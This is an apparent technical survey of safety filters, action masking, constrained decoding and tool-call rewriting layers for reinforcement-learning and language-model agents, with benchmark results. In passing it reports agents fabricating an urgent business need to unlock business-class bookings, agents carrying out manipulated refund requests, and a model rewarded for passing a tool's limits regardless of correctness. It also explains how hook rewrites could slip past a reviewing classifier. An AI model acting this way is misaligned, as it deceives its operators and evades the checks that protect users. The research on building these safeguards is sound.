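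Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. They also prove that the filter's placement makes no difference to some algorithms. A2C, for example, samples actions from a distribution and uses a critic that scores states instead of actions, so its updates are identical either way. Placement does matter for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor outputs a single action. When the filter is in the environment, aliasing reduces the actor's gradient to exactly zero only if the critic is perfect. A real critic is a smooth approximation, and its errors can leave a small gradient for the actor to follow. When the filter is in the policy, the projection itself causes the zero gradient, however accurate the critic is.

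When the filter is part of the environment, designers subtract the penalty from the reward. This does not help when the filter is part of the policy, because the training signal still has to pass through the projection. Designers can instead add the distance between the proposed action and its projection directly to the actor's loss, but this moves the actor's proposed actions only as far as the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that bypasses the filter and estimates all future penalties from the proposed action, which can move the actor's proposed actions into the interior of the safe set.

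They tested TD3 on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns, and values closer to zero are again better. Each remedy's results are for the best of four penalty weights.

| Task | Environment | Environment, with penalty | Policy | Policy, with better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
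| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse on every task except the pendulum, partly because several training runs never converged. With remedies, at least one version with the filter in the policy always matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment and a penalty in statistical tests. Training with the filter in the policy also took roughly 3 to 12 times as long. Results varied widely between runs, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference.

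The penalty does not always help. On the pendulum and building tasks, TD3 with the filter in the environment did worse with the penalty at every weight tested. In the building task, even the smallest weight cut interventions from about 17 to 3 per simulated day, and larger weights nearly eliminated them, but the return fell because the agent had learned to stay away from the limits even when this hurt its task performance. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, A2C's return dropped from −19.5 to −22.0 with the smallest weight and to −56.1 with the largest. The advice from the earlier benchmark therefore seems to hold best where acting safely also helps with the task, and even there the weight needs tuning.

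### Does a filter limit what an agent can achieve?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, argue that safety filters do not limit the performance an agent can reach. Researchers have often assumed that they do, and that they also slow learning. A plausible reason is that an agent that does not know about the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the machine jerks back and forth as the filter overrides them.

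Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever, and call an action safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside Ω*. A filter F is perfect if, in every state s in Ω*:

1. F(s, a) is safe, for every proposed action a
2. F(s, a) = a, whenever a is already safe

The second condition expresses the same idea as minimal interference. With such a filter, Oh and colleagues prove three things. The agent never leaves Ω* during training, whatever the learning algorithm does. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. And if the trained policy comes within ε of the best possible result in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter satisfies

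V(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε

where V(s) is its expected total reward from state s, with later rewards discounted, and V*(s) is the most that any safe policy could earn from there. As training drives ε towards zero, the filtered agent approaches the best safe performance.

This is to be expected, because the filter executes only safe actions and the agent can get any safe action executed by proposing it. A filtered agent can therefore follow any safe policy and no unsafe one, so the best policy available to it is the best safe policy. The filter's choice of substitute action does not change this optimum, so in the limit a failsafe controller does as well as a projection.

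The theorem assumes that training starts inside Ω*, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the rewards nor the environment's behaviour changes over time. It also assumes a perfect filter, which is the hardest assumption to meet. The payment check that rejects a safe payment because a refund has not reached the ledger violates the second condition, and training cannot recover the actions it wrongly rules out. The agent must also keep the filter after training, because the theorem covers only the policy and filter together.

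The result also doesn't cover the speed of learning, because it applies only in the limit and only to algorithms that converge. It is therefore consistent with the evidence on aliasing: the filter leaves the best safe policy within reach, but it can still remove the signal a particular algorithm needs to find it. Markgraf and colleagues likewise found equal optima in theory but large differences between trained agents.

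Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In one task the car drives to a goal without hitting four pillars or a wall, and in the other it circles as fast as it can inside a square wall. They trained SAC with two filters. One uses a neural network to check whether the proposed action is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback routine, and accepts the action only if the car can then reach a known safe state, such as standing still.

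The simulating filter allowed no violations in either task over five training runs. The neural filter allowed some, but fewer than either comparison method: SAC with no filter, where a violation ended the episode, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations instead of ruling them out. The filtered agents finished with returns at least as high as the others. On the circling task, the simulating filter also sped up learning and raised the final return, probably because the reward encourages the car to drive fast near a wall and the filter prevented many useless crashes.

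These experiments are good evidence against the claim that filters always hurt, but they do not test the theorem directly. Neither filter is known to be perfect, and nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The filtered agents beat or matched other trained agents, which may have been well short of the optimum. The simulating filter also benefits from the car being safe once it stops, since the drone cannot make itself safe by stopping.

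### Learned filters, and states with no safe action

Later work shows the importance of training with the filter in place. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to a filter learned entirely from experience, without a model of the machine. One network estimates the worst future harm if the agent takes a given action and then behaves as safely as possible. A second network, the filter, learns to make the smallest change to the action that brings this estimate below a threshold. The policy trains on the task reward alone, with the filter active throughout.

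On a version of the car-circling task, this system earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy without adapting it to the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of runs were unsafe. Adding a filter after training can therefore reduce performance by more than half, which may partly explain why filters have a bad reputation. When the researchers kept a finished filter fixed and trained a new policy through it, the return was 18.5, again with no violations.

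The method also worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without any part of its body entering areas that represented people. The robot stayed out of these areas in 80.4% of runs without the filter and 99.95% with it. The filtered robot achieved 97% of the unfiltered robot's return.

The same work deals with a case that the theorem excludes, in which someone pushes the robot so hard that no action will keep it both upright and out of the protected area. Sometimes no action will keep it out at all. Projection then fails because there is no closest safe action, whereas the learned filter moves towards the action with the lowest predicted harm. With this filter, the robot gave up its balance after a strong push and fell away from the protected area, both in simulation and in real-world demonstrations. It stayed out of the area in 85.5% of simulated pushes, only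 slightly more than the 84.5% for the best conventional filter, and it earned a lower task return.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned filter loses the formal guarantee. The filter is trained to balance safety against changing actions as little as possible, and the result depends on the weight given to each. In one simple test problem, cutting the maximum weight on safety to a quarter of its usual value reduced the share of safe runs from 100% to 0.01%.

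All of these systems still need the filter after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) aims to remove this need for an agent that learns to drive a simulated racing car by copying demonstrations. Training alternates between steps that bring the agent's actions closer to the demonstrations and steps that pull them towards their safe projections. The finished agent drives without a filter. It matched the lap time of ordinary imitation while cutting the share of episodes with a violation from 15% to 1%, about a sixth of the rate achieved by a penalty at its best weight. Cao and Borrelli also derive conditions under which violations on the training states would disappear, but the racing task does not meet them. The agent would therefore still need a filter wherever a single violation is unacceptable.

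## Removing forbidden options before the agent chooses

Masking limits what the agent can propose, whereas blocking, replacement and projection deal with an action after the agent has proposed it. Masking requires a finite list of options. Many game-playing agents have one, and so do language models, which pick each piece of text from a fixed vocabulary.

### Masking a list of actions

A reinforcement-learning agent of this kind usually has a neural network that gives each action a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To mask an action, the layer replaces its score with a huge negative number before softmax runs. The forbidden action's probability drops to practically zero, and the others grow in proportion:

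π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s), if the rules allow a in state s

π′(a | s) = 0, otherwise

Here π is the network's own policy, π′ is the masked policy, and Z(s) is the total probability that π gives to the allowed actions. Suppose the bill-paying agent can pay 10, 20, 40 or 70 and scores them equally, so each has a probability of 25%. If 40 is left in the budget, the layer masks the payment of 70, and the probability of each of the other three rises to 33%.

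Programmers had masked invalid actions in large game-playing systems for years without checking whether masking interfered with learning. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) showed that it does not. Algorithms such as PPO calculate how a small change in each score would change the expected reward, and it was unclear whether this calculation still held when something outside the network supplied a mask. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the policy gradient theorem applies and the result is a valid policy gradient for the masked policy π′.

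The paper's worked example also has four equal scores. The agent takes the first action and earns a reward of 1. Without a mask, the gradient is +0.75 for the first score and −0.25 for each of the others. With one action masked, it is +0.67 for the first score, −0.33 for each of the other two unmasked scores, and zero for the masked one.

### What a masked agent does not learn

The zero gradient is correct for the masked policy, because changing the score of an impossible action doesn't affect what the agent does. But it also means the agent gets no signal that a payment of 70 is a bad idea. In a real network the actions share most of their parameters, so the masked score may still change as the agent learns about other things, but nothing in training specifically lowers it.

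Huang and Ontañón measured the effects of masking in a simplified strategy game where the agent has to harvest resources. At each step the agent selects a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit it can command, so a random selection is valid one time in 8 on the smallest map and about one time in 300 on the largest. The researchers masked invalid selections for some agents during training and penalized others for making them.

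The masked agents earned the target return of 40 on all four map sizes. The penalised agents matched this only on the smallest map, with one of the four penalty sizes. On the larger maps, none of them averaged a return above 1. Most had learned to avoid nearly all invalid selections before they learned how to harvest anything.

The researchers then removed the mask from the trained agents. The agents' return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the second-largest map, they made about 165 invalid selections per game of at most 200 steps. They could still harvest, but they had never learned which selections were invalid. Like the agents trained with a filter, agents trained with a mask need their safety layer for as long as they operate.

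With masking, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so the designer does not have to decide which one to record, as they would with replacement or projection. The training code still has to compute updates from the masked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón also tried sampling from the masked policy while updating as if there were no mask. The returns were mostly as good, but the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to reach the target, compared with 18% for agents with correct masking.

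### Constrained decoding

A language model picks pieces of text called tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. In constrained decoding, a program masks some of the tokens before each pick. The constraint is most often a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the program masks every token that would provably lead to output outside the grammar. The formula is the same as for game actions, with the text so far as the state.

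The method also works for safety rules if a program can tell from unfinished text whether an allowed ending exists. It guarantees that finished output obeys the rules. However, the mask depends only on whether an allowed ending exists, not on how likely the model is to write one.

Suppose the bill-paying agent is about to write a tool call. The model assigns probability 0.9 to the payment tool and 0.1 to a tool that messages the user. The rules allow any message, but they allow payments only up to 40, and only 1% of the payment calls the model would write are that small.

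| Tool | Model's probability | Share of its calls that the rules allow | Probability of an allowed call | Probability among allowed calls | Probability with token masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 8% | 90% |
| Message | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 92% | 10% |

If the layer drew whole calls from the model and discarded the forbidden ones, 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of the remaining calls would be payments and the rest would be messages. Token-by-token masking leaves the probability of choosing the payment tool at 90%, because a payment of 40 or less is still possible when the model writes the tool's name. The mask then blocks every amount above 40, so the model has to write an amount of 40 or less, which it would otherwise do in only one payment in a hundred. The supplier therefore gets a small payment in 90% of runs, rather than 8%.

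### Grammar-aligned decoding

This analysis comes from Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They define the correct target as the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs, so that if the model considers one valid output twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely. To sample from this target one token at a time, the decoder has to weight each token by what they call its expected future grammaticality:

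Q(w | prefix) ∝ P(w | prefix) × c(prefix + w)

P is the model's probability for token w, and c is the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from w without constraints. In the table, c is 0.01 for the payment tool and 1 for the message tool. Ordinary masking uses 1 for both, because it treats every c above zero as 1.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a grammar that accepts 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. They told the model Mixtral-8x7B to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% of the time with masking. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out a simpler case in which the model has no preference among the 17 valid strings. Each should then appear one time in 17,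 but masking produces 00000 half the time.

The distortion can build up over a long output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that masking multiplies the probability of a valid output by 1/Z at every step, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. For the payment call, Z is 0.01 at the step where the model writes the amount, so masking inflates a probability of 0.009 to 0.9. The paper also shows that each masked step is a projection, meaning it gives the allowed distribution closest to the model's own. But projecting each token separately does not give the closest distribution over whole calls.

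Drawing whole outputs and discarding the invalid ones gives exactly the right distribution, but it would take about nine attempts per call in the payment example and far more with a strict grammar. Park and colleagues propose ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed along each path it has sampled. In the payment example, a single sampled payment would correct c from 1 to about 0.01, and the next draw would have about an 8% chance of selecting the payment tool.

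ASAp converges much more slowly on real tasks. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems, and on some of them the distribution had barely improved by the end. Getting closer to the model's distribution did not always produce better answers. On one programming problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct samples and ordinary masking gave 12. On another, ASAp gave 69 and masking gave 363, because masking's bias happened to favour the right answer.

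ASAp also suits a safety layer poorly, because the layer's rules depend on things like the remaining budget. What ASAp learns about one transcript does not carry over to the next, and an agent usually needs only one call per transcript. *The Parser Already Knows* proposes a lighter correction. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards it for the complete output, much as Huang and Ontañón trained their agents with masks. If the payment calls a model starts tend to end badly under the mask, this training should make it start fewer.

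### Accuracy under constraints

A mask can also forbid valid output, just as a safety function can reject a safe payment. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied a tool that masks tokens as a model writes TypeScript, which is meant to ensure that the program compiles. The tool doesn't support the whole language. For example, it rejects valid calls to functions defined later in the program.

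Six older open models attempted short programming problems with and without the mask. In almost every comparison, more programs passed all the tests without it. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one problem set without the mask and 72.3% with it. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 35.7% and 32.0%. Part of the loss came from runs that hit the time or length limit, which almost never happened without the mask.

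In one problem the model had to count palindromes, and without constraints it called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down. When the mask blocked that name after "is", the model wrote `isNaN` instead, an existing function that tests whether something is not a number. It then wrote a helper function that it never called, and the program compiled but gave the wrong answer.

To test whether the gaps in the tool were the cause, Biagiola and colleagues used TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could build a complete mask. The complete mask improved accuracy by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from the mask, accuracy fell by as much as 97%. Masking therefore seems to help when it removes only real errors, and weaker models benefit more because they make more errors.

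Training the models to stay within the TypeScript tool's limits narrowed the gap, but not always in a useful way. On one problem set, the masked Qwen model gained 5.3 points. The masked and unmasked Gemma models both scored about 32%, but only because the unmasked one got worse. It had been rewarded for staying within the tool's limits, whether or not the program worked.

### Agent-C: discarding a call and sampling again

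For an agent, the constraint concerns what a tool call does, and often what came before it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a safety layer that enforces rules about the order of calls. One rule for an online shop allows the agent to read an order's details only if it has already looked up the customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas. When the agent writes a call, a solver checks whether the run so far, with this call added, could still finish without breaking a rule. The check can also query the shop's database for facts missing from the transcript.

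Agent-C has two ways of generating calls. The first needs access to the model's token probabilities. It masks tokens that do not fit the format of a tool call while the model writes the tool's name and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, the layer deletes it and the model writes it again. Once the call is complete, the solver checks it against the rules. If the call fails, the layer deletes it and has the model write another.

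The second way is for models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose providers do not expose all the token probabilities. The layer gets a complete call from the model and checks it. If the call fails the check, the layer discards it and resends the whole prompt. In both versions, the rejected call never reaches the transcript. The layer adds an error message listing possible reasons for the failure only if the model uses up its retries.

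Agent-C uses a mask to enforce the format of a call, but it enforces the safety rules by rejecting finished calls. The transcript contains only the call that passed, as it would with masking.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service test described above. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without breaking a rule. The figures in brackets show how often agents followed the rules when they had no safety layer. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs.

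| Model | Retail, no layer | Retail, Agent-C | Airline, no layer | Airline, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% (23.5%) | 42.1% | 12.0% (34.7%) | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.5% (31.4%) | 52.8% | 14.7% (30.7%) | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% (37.7%) | 53.3% | 17.3% (35.3%) | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% (93.0%) | 80.5% | 42.0% (70.0%) | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% (91.9%) | 73.6% | 38.0% (71.3%) | 42.8% |

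The scoring explains part of the Qwen models' very large gains. A run that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if the customer gets what they asked for, so Qwen3-8B could not have scored above 23.5% on the retail tasks without the layer. The design also guarantees the perfect record on following the rules, since the test applies the same rules that the layer enforces. The gains for Claude and GPT-5 are small, but they are better evidence that the layer does not hinder the agent.

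In another 34 tasks, a simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as sending a refund to a different account. Without a layer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail cases and 12% of the airline cases. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests.

Qwen3-8B completed more tasks with backtracking than with reprompting, which means sending the prompt again. It completed 42.1% of retail tasks compared with 36.5%, and 39.3% of airline tasks compared with 36.7%. Backtracking also used far fewer tokens. On the airline tasks, the model wrote an average of 415 tokens per call with backtracking, of which the layer discarded 23. With reprompting, it wrote 899, of which the layer discarded 498.

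Kamath and colleagues also ran AgentSpec, configured to reject forbidden calls with an error message. It completed fewer tasks in five of the six comparisons, and slightly more with Qwen3-32B on the airline tasks (38.7% against 35.8%). These results are weak evidence on whether resampling is better than an error message, because the AgentSpec rules also missed many violations.

### MENTOR: a token shield and a prompt shield

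*MENTOR* allows a closer comparison because it applies the same rules in two ways. A language model translates a company's written manual into temporal logic and constraints on arguments. An algorithm then works out, for each point in a task, which calls are unsafe and which are "progressing", meaning they fulfil something the manual still requires. If the manual says to check the distance before booking a trip, at the start every booking is unsafe and the distance check is progressing. Ending the task is also unsafe until the agent has made the booking, although MENTOR drops this requirement after a set number of calls.

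In the mode without masking, called the prompt shield, the layer returns the violated rule and a suggested call when a call is unsafe. If a call is safe but work remains, the layer runs it and adds a reminder to the result.

The token shield changes the probabilities while the model is writing the call:

- a token that can lead only to unsafe calls gets probability 0
- a token that continues a progressing call gets p + ηb
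- any other token keeps its probability p

The layer then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the experiments, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and goes up with each step without the progressing call. If the model gives the distance check a probability of 2% and nothing is masked, the boost raises it to 0.52/1.5, or about 35%. If the agent makes some other call, the next boost raises it to 1.02/2, or 51%.

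The token shield cannot guarantee safety alone because it treats each argument separately, and two acceptable values can still form an unsafe combination. The layer also checks the finished call and returns the same advice as the prompt shield, so the experiment in effect compares feedback alone with feedback plus masking and boosting.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts with no shield, with the prompt shield and with the token shield. Each of the four sets contains between 43 and 57 tasks, and most standard errors are between 5 and 8 points.

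| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 21 / 38 | 21 / 9 / 42 | 5 / 18 / 30 | 20 / 36 / 57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45 / 64 / 55 | 33 / 77 / 37 | 11 / 26 / 40 | 36 / 57 / 61 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 51 / 77 / 57 | 23 / 79 / 65 | 16 / 25 / 25 | 34 / 66 / 50 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 60 / 70 / 66 | 53 / 65 / 58 | 21 / 39 / 18 | 52 / 64 / 55 |

Qwen3.6, the largest of the models, always did better with the prompt shield. Llama 3.1, the oldest, always did better with the token shield. In one task, for example, a patient had low magnesium, and the manual required the agent to check the inventory before giving any food. Without a shield, Llama gave the patient milk without checking. The prompt shield blocked this and named the inventory check as the next step, but Llama repeated the blocked call and tried others until the run ended with the patient untreated.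 The token shield masked the call to give food and boosted the inventory check. Llama then checked the inventory, found cheese in stock and gave it to the patient.

*MENTOR* concludes that the prompt shield works best for stronger models, which can act on its feedback. Its results on a second benchmark, AgentOrca, complicate this:

| Model | Bank | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 / 76 / 43 | 0 / 85 / 59 |
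| Qwen3 8B | 37 / 80 / 63 | 23 / 92 / 79 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33 / 80 / 67 | 15 / 82 / 74 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82 / 90 / 84 | 87 / 92 / 90 |

Here the prompt shield did best every time, even with Llama. Evidently, whether a weak model can use feedback depends on the task as well as the model.

The token shield also tended to make runs longer. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 proposed an average of 14.2 calls per task with the token shield and 4.2 with the prompt shield. The token shield needs access to token probabilities and has to be rebuilt for each model's format, so the researchers could test only the prompt shield on proprietary models. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 14 to 27 points across the four sets in the first table, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 3 to 14.

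### Is masking a silent rewrite?

With masking, the transcript matches what the supplier received, so the agent correctly believes that it paid 40 and can truthfully tell its user so. In this respect masking is clearly better than a silent rewrite.

The agent may still misunderstand its own decision. Suppose it writes "I will pay this invoice in full" just before the call. The transcript then shows a plan to pay 70 followed by a call for 40, with no explanation for the difference. The model might treat the smaller amount as a mistake and try again, or give the user a made-up reason for the part payment. In the `isNaN` program, a model built on a choice that a mask had forced on it. None of these experiments asked an agent to explain such a choice, so they don't show how often it would get the reason wrong. Stating the budget rule in the agent's instructions, or adding a note when the mask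 removes something, would give it the true reason.

Agent-C comes closer to a silent rewrite, because the model writes the forbidden call before the layer deletes it. The model also writes the replacement, which is therefore more likely to suit the task than one the layer chose. But the agent has no record of the deleted call. MENTOR's boost raises a different concern, because it can change which of two safe calls the agent makes.

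Removing a forbidden option, rather than refusing it, can avoid showing the agent how to get around a rule. In *MENTOR*'s travel tasks, the booking tool refused business-class flights and indicated that they required an urgent business need. Unshielded agents often invented one. An agent never offered business class would not have received that hint.

If a hijacked agent tries to read another customer's order and Agent-C discards the call, a log copied from the transcript will show nothing unusual, so the layer has to log discarded calls itself. Pure masking leaves no complete forbidden call to log, but the layer can record which tokens it removed and how much probability they had. In the payment example, an auditor could see from this record that the mask removed 99% of the probability when the model wrote the amount, so the model would almost certainly have exceeded the budget without the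 mask.

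## Rewriting a tool call, and what the agent then believes

A masked agent writes every call that runs, even when the mask has steered it. If a safety layer instead waits for a finished call and executes a different one, the call that runs is no longer the one the agent wrote. Common tools for building agents make such rewrites easy, but they differ in which of the two calls they show the agent afterwards.

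### Hooks that change the input

In Claude Code, a hook can run just before a tool does. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a field called `updatedInput`, which replaces the entire input of the call, so a hook that cuts a payment from 70 to 40 must also return the recipient and every other unchanged field. Claude Code applies its permission rules to the changed input. The hook can approve the changed call or have Claude Code show it to the user for confirmation.

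Claude reads the reason a hook gives for denying a call, but if the hook changes the call and allows it, the reason goes only to a debug log. Claude isn't told about the rewrite unless the developer also fills in the `additionalContext` field, whose text Claude Code places next to the tool's result.

The tool's result may still reveal the change. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes an example hook that puts `/sandbox` in front of every path Claude tries to write to. The result includes the path the tool used, so Claude asks for one folder and reads that the file is in another. The hook adds no explanation, so Claude might work out that something redirected the file, or it might take the path for a mistake and write the file again.

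Rewrites cause a further problem in auto mode, where a classifier reviews calls so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The classifier reviews the input Claude wrote, so if a hook changes that input afterwards, an unreviewed call could run. Claude Code can therefore deny the changed call and tell Claude that a hook altered it after the review. Claude may then issue the changed call itself. If it repeats the changed input exactly, Claude Code ignores any further changes from the hook, so the classifier has reviewed the call that runs. This turns the rewrite into a return, and the transcript shows the call that actually ran. Some hooks can still change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial.

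Bugs can also make the two versions differ. Anthropic fixed one in its Python toolkit that sent some tools empty arguments instead of Claude's after a developer's code had approved the call unchanged. Cursor, another coding agent, had the opposite fault. In a 2026 forum thread, *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, Cursor confirmed that when a hook changed the text of a file, the program dropped the change and wrote the original. If a hook had removed a password from the text, the program would still have written the password to the file, without warning the hook's author.

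### Edits by a human reviewer

A person can make the change instead. *Human in the loop*, a documentation page for the agent-building toolkit LangChain, describes middleware that pauses the agent before certain tool calls and waits for a reviewer. The reviewer can approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or, if the tool is meant to ask someone a question, supply the result. The page's example of an edit is changing an email's recipient before it is sent.

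In November 2025, users reported that agents proposed the original tool call again after a reviewer had edited it. In *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, the developer lesong36 posted a run with GPT-5 nano in which the user asked for an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". The reviewer changed the subject to "this is a test" and the body to "don't reply". The edited email was sent, but the agent then proposed the original one again. The reviewer had attached a message asking the agent to drop the original call, but the printed transcript does not contain that message. Another user, hopegood, described the same behaviour in a separate bug report.

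The printed transcript shows the edited call in place of the original, so the agent had an accurate record of what ran. But it could also still read the user's request, and nobody had sent the email it asked for. Nothing in the transcript indicated that a person had decided against the original call, so it was reasonable for the agent to try again.

zhangzhefang-github (2025) proposed a fix based on a different diagnosis, which was that the edit did not always persist in the stored transcript and the model could still see its original call. The fix made the replacement permanent, then added a notice before the tool's result and a reminder after it. Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to repeat the original call. The next version of the reminder used capital letters, told the model that the task was complete and forbade it to run the tool again. In tests of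 that version with Llama 3.3 70B, zhangzhefang-github saw no repeats, but still advised developers to put similar instructions in the agent's prompt.

The notice also caused errors with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI's interface requires the result of a tool call to come directly after the call and rejected transcripts with a notice in between. The fix was to move the notice into the model's own message, beside the call. The interface accepted this, but the model's message then contained a sentence that the model had not written.

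By default, LangChain's middleware now adds a note before the result of an edited call, telling the model that a human reviewer replaced the call. Developers can change the note or turn it off. The documentation still advises reviewers to make only small edits, because large ones may lead the model to run the tool several times.

### Redacted data and the "Modify" operation

Some rewrites are meant to keep personal data away from a tool. Anthropic recommends redacting outgoing data with a hook before the tool runs, and incoming data with a hook after it runs. The outgoing hook protects the data only from the tool. If Claude wrote a customer's account number in its call and the transcript keeps that call, Claude will read the number again at every later step.

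Tallam's architecture changes the agent's copy too. Its "Modify" operation replaces the proposed action a with a rewritten action a′ = r(a), and the agent then reasons from a′ as its own action. The operation can also rewrite plans, search queries and tool results. In Tallam's example, the layer replaces a sensitive identifier in a call with a token that stands for it.

This works well if the token keeps its meaning. Suppose the layer replaces account number 4417 with "account-A" everywhere, and restores the real number whenever an approved tool needs it. The agent can then look up the account, write about it and pay from it without handling the number. But if a tool searches for the literal text "account-A", it will find nothing, and the agent may conclude that the account does not exist. A generic placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" is worse, because two different customers would look the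 same.

In the invoice example, the agent would correctly believe that 40 had gone out, but it would also read, falsely, that it had chosen to pay 40. Tallam's audit record covers every intervention, so an auditor could find out what happened even though the agent could not. Tallam measured the decision engine but leaves a full test with live agents to future work, so the effect of "Modify" on an agent's later behaviour is unknown.

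### What the agent infers from the wrong action

When an agent sees the result of an action, it learns something about the world only by combining the result with what it did. In symbols, if b(h) is its belief in some hypothesis h before it makes an observation o, its belief afterwards is

b′(h) ∝ b(h) × P(o | h, a)

where a is the action. The correct a is the executed action, but after a silent rewrite the agent uses the proposed one, because that is the one in its transcript.

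In the running example, the agent reads "payment completed" after its call for 70 and may record 70 in the ledger, although 30 is still owed. It also wrongly concludes that it has spent 130 from a budget of 100 without being stopped, which looks like evidence that nobody enforces the limit.

A later observation can make things worse. Suppose the bank account held 500 before the payment. The agent checks the balance, expecting 430, and sees 460. It knows two possible explanations:

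- The balance tool is faulty. The agent gave this a probability of 10% beforehand, and a faulty tool would show 460 with probability 0.2.
- The tool works and the payment of 70 ran as written. The agent would then see 460 only if something else had happened, such as a refund of exactly 30 arriving at the same moment. It gives this a probability of 0.01.

Its new belief that the tool is faulty is

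(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.020 / 0.029 ≈ 69%

The tool was working correctly. If the same thing happens with a second payment, and the two errors would be independent, the agent's belief rises to 98%. By then it will probably ignore the balance tool, the one source that could have corrected its first mistake. The arithmetic is correct, and a more careful reasoner with the same transcript would get the same answer.

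If the agent knows that 40 went out, it should expect to see 460. If the probability of seeing 460 is 0.9 when the tool works, the agent's belief that the tool is faulty drops to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 2%.

A designer could instead tell the agent in advance that the layer sometimes rewrites payments. This helps the agent identify a rewrite, but it also makes the agent less sure of every ordinary payment. Suppose the agent gives a rewrite a probability of 5%, a faulty tool 10%, and neither 85%. After seeing 460, it gives a rewrite 61% and a faulty tool 27%. But "payment completed" appears whether or not the layer rewrote the payment, so the agent can never be more than 95% sure what it paid unless it checks, and each check takes another tool call.

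These calculations show that better reasoning alone would not solve the problem, because the error is in the data. Language models do not carry out such calculations explicitly, and the percentages are not meant as predictions.

### Three ways to correct the transcript

The layer can leave the original call and add a notice, replace the call, or have the tool's result describe what actually ran. Any of these would prevent the mistake about the balance tool if the agent takes the correction into account, but each leaves a different problem.

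| Remedy | Call in the transcript | Result in the transcript | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (silent rewrite) | 70 | "Payment completed" | The agent believes it has settled the invoice |
| Add a notice | 70 | "Payment completed", plus a note that the layer paid 40 | The agent overlooks the note or misreads it |
| Replace the call | 40 | "Payment completed" | The agent has no reason for the 40 and proposes 70 again |
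| Report the change in the result | 70 | A receipt for 40 | The agent blames the payment tool for the difference |

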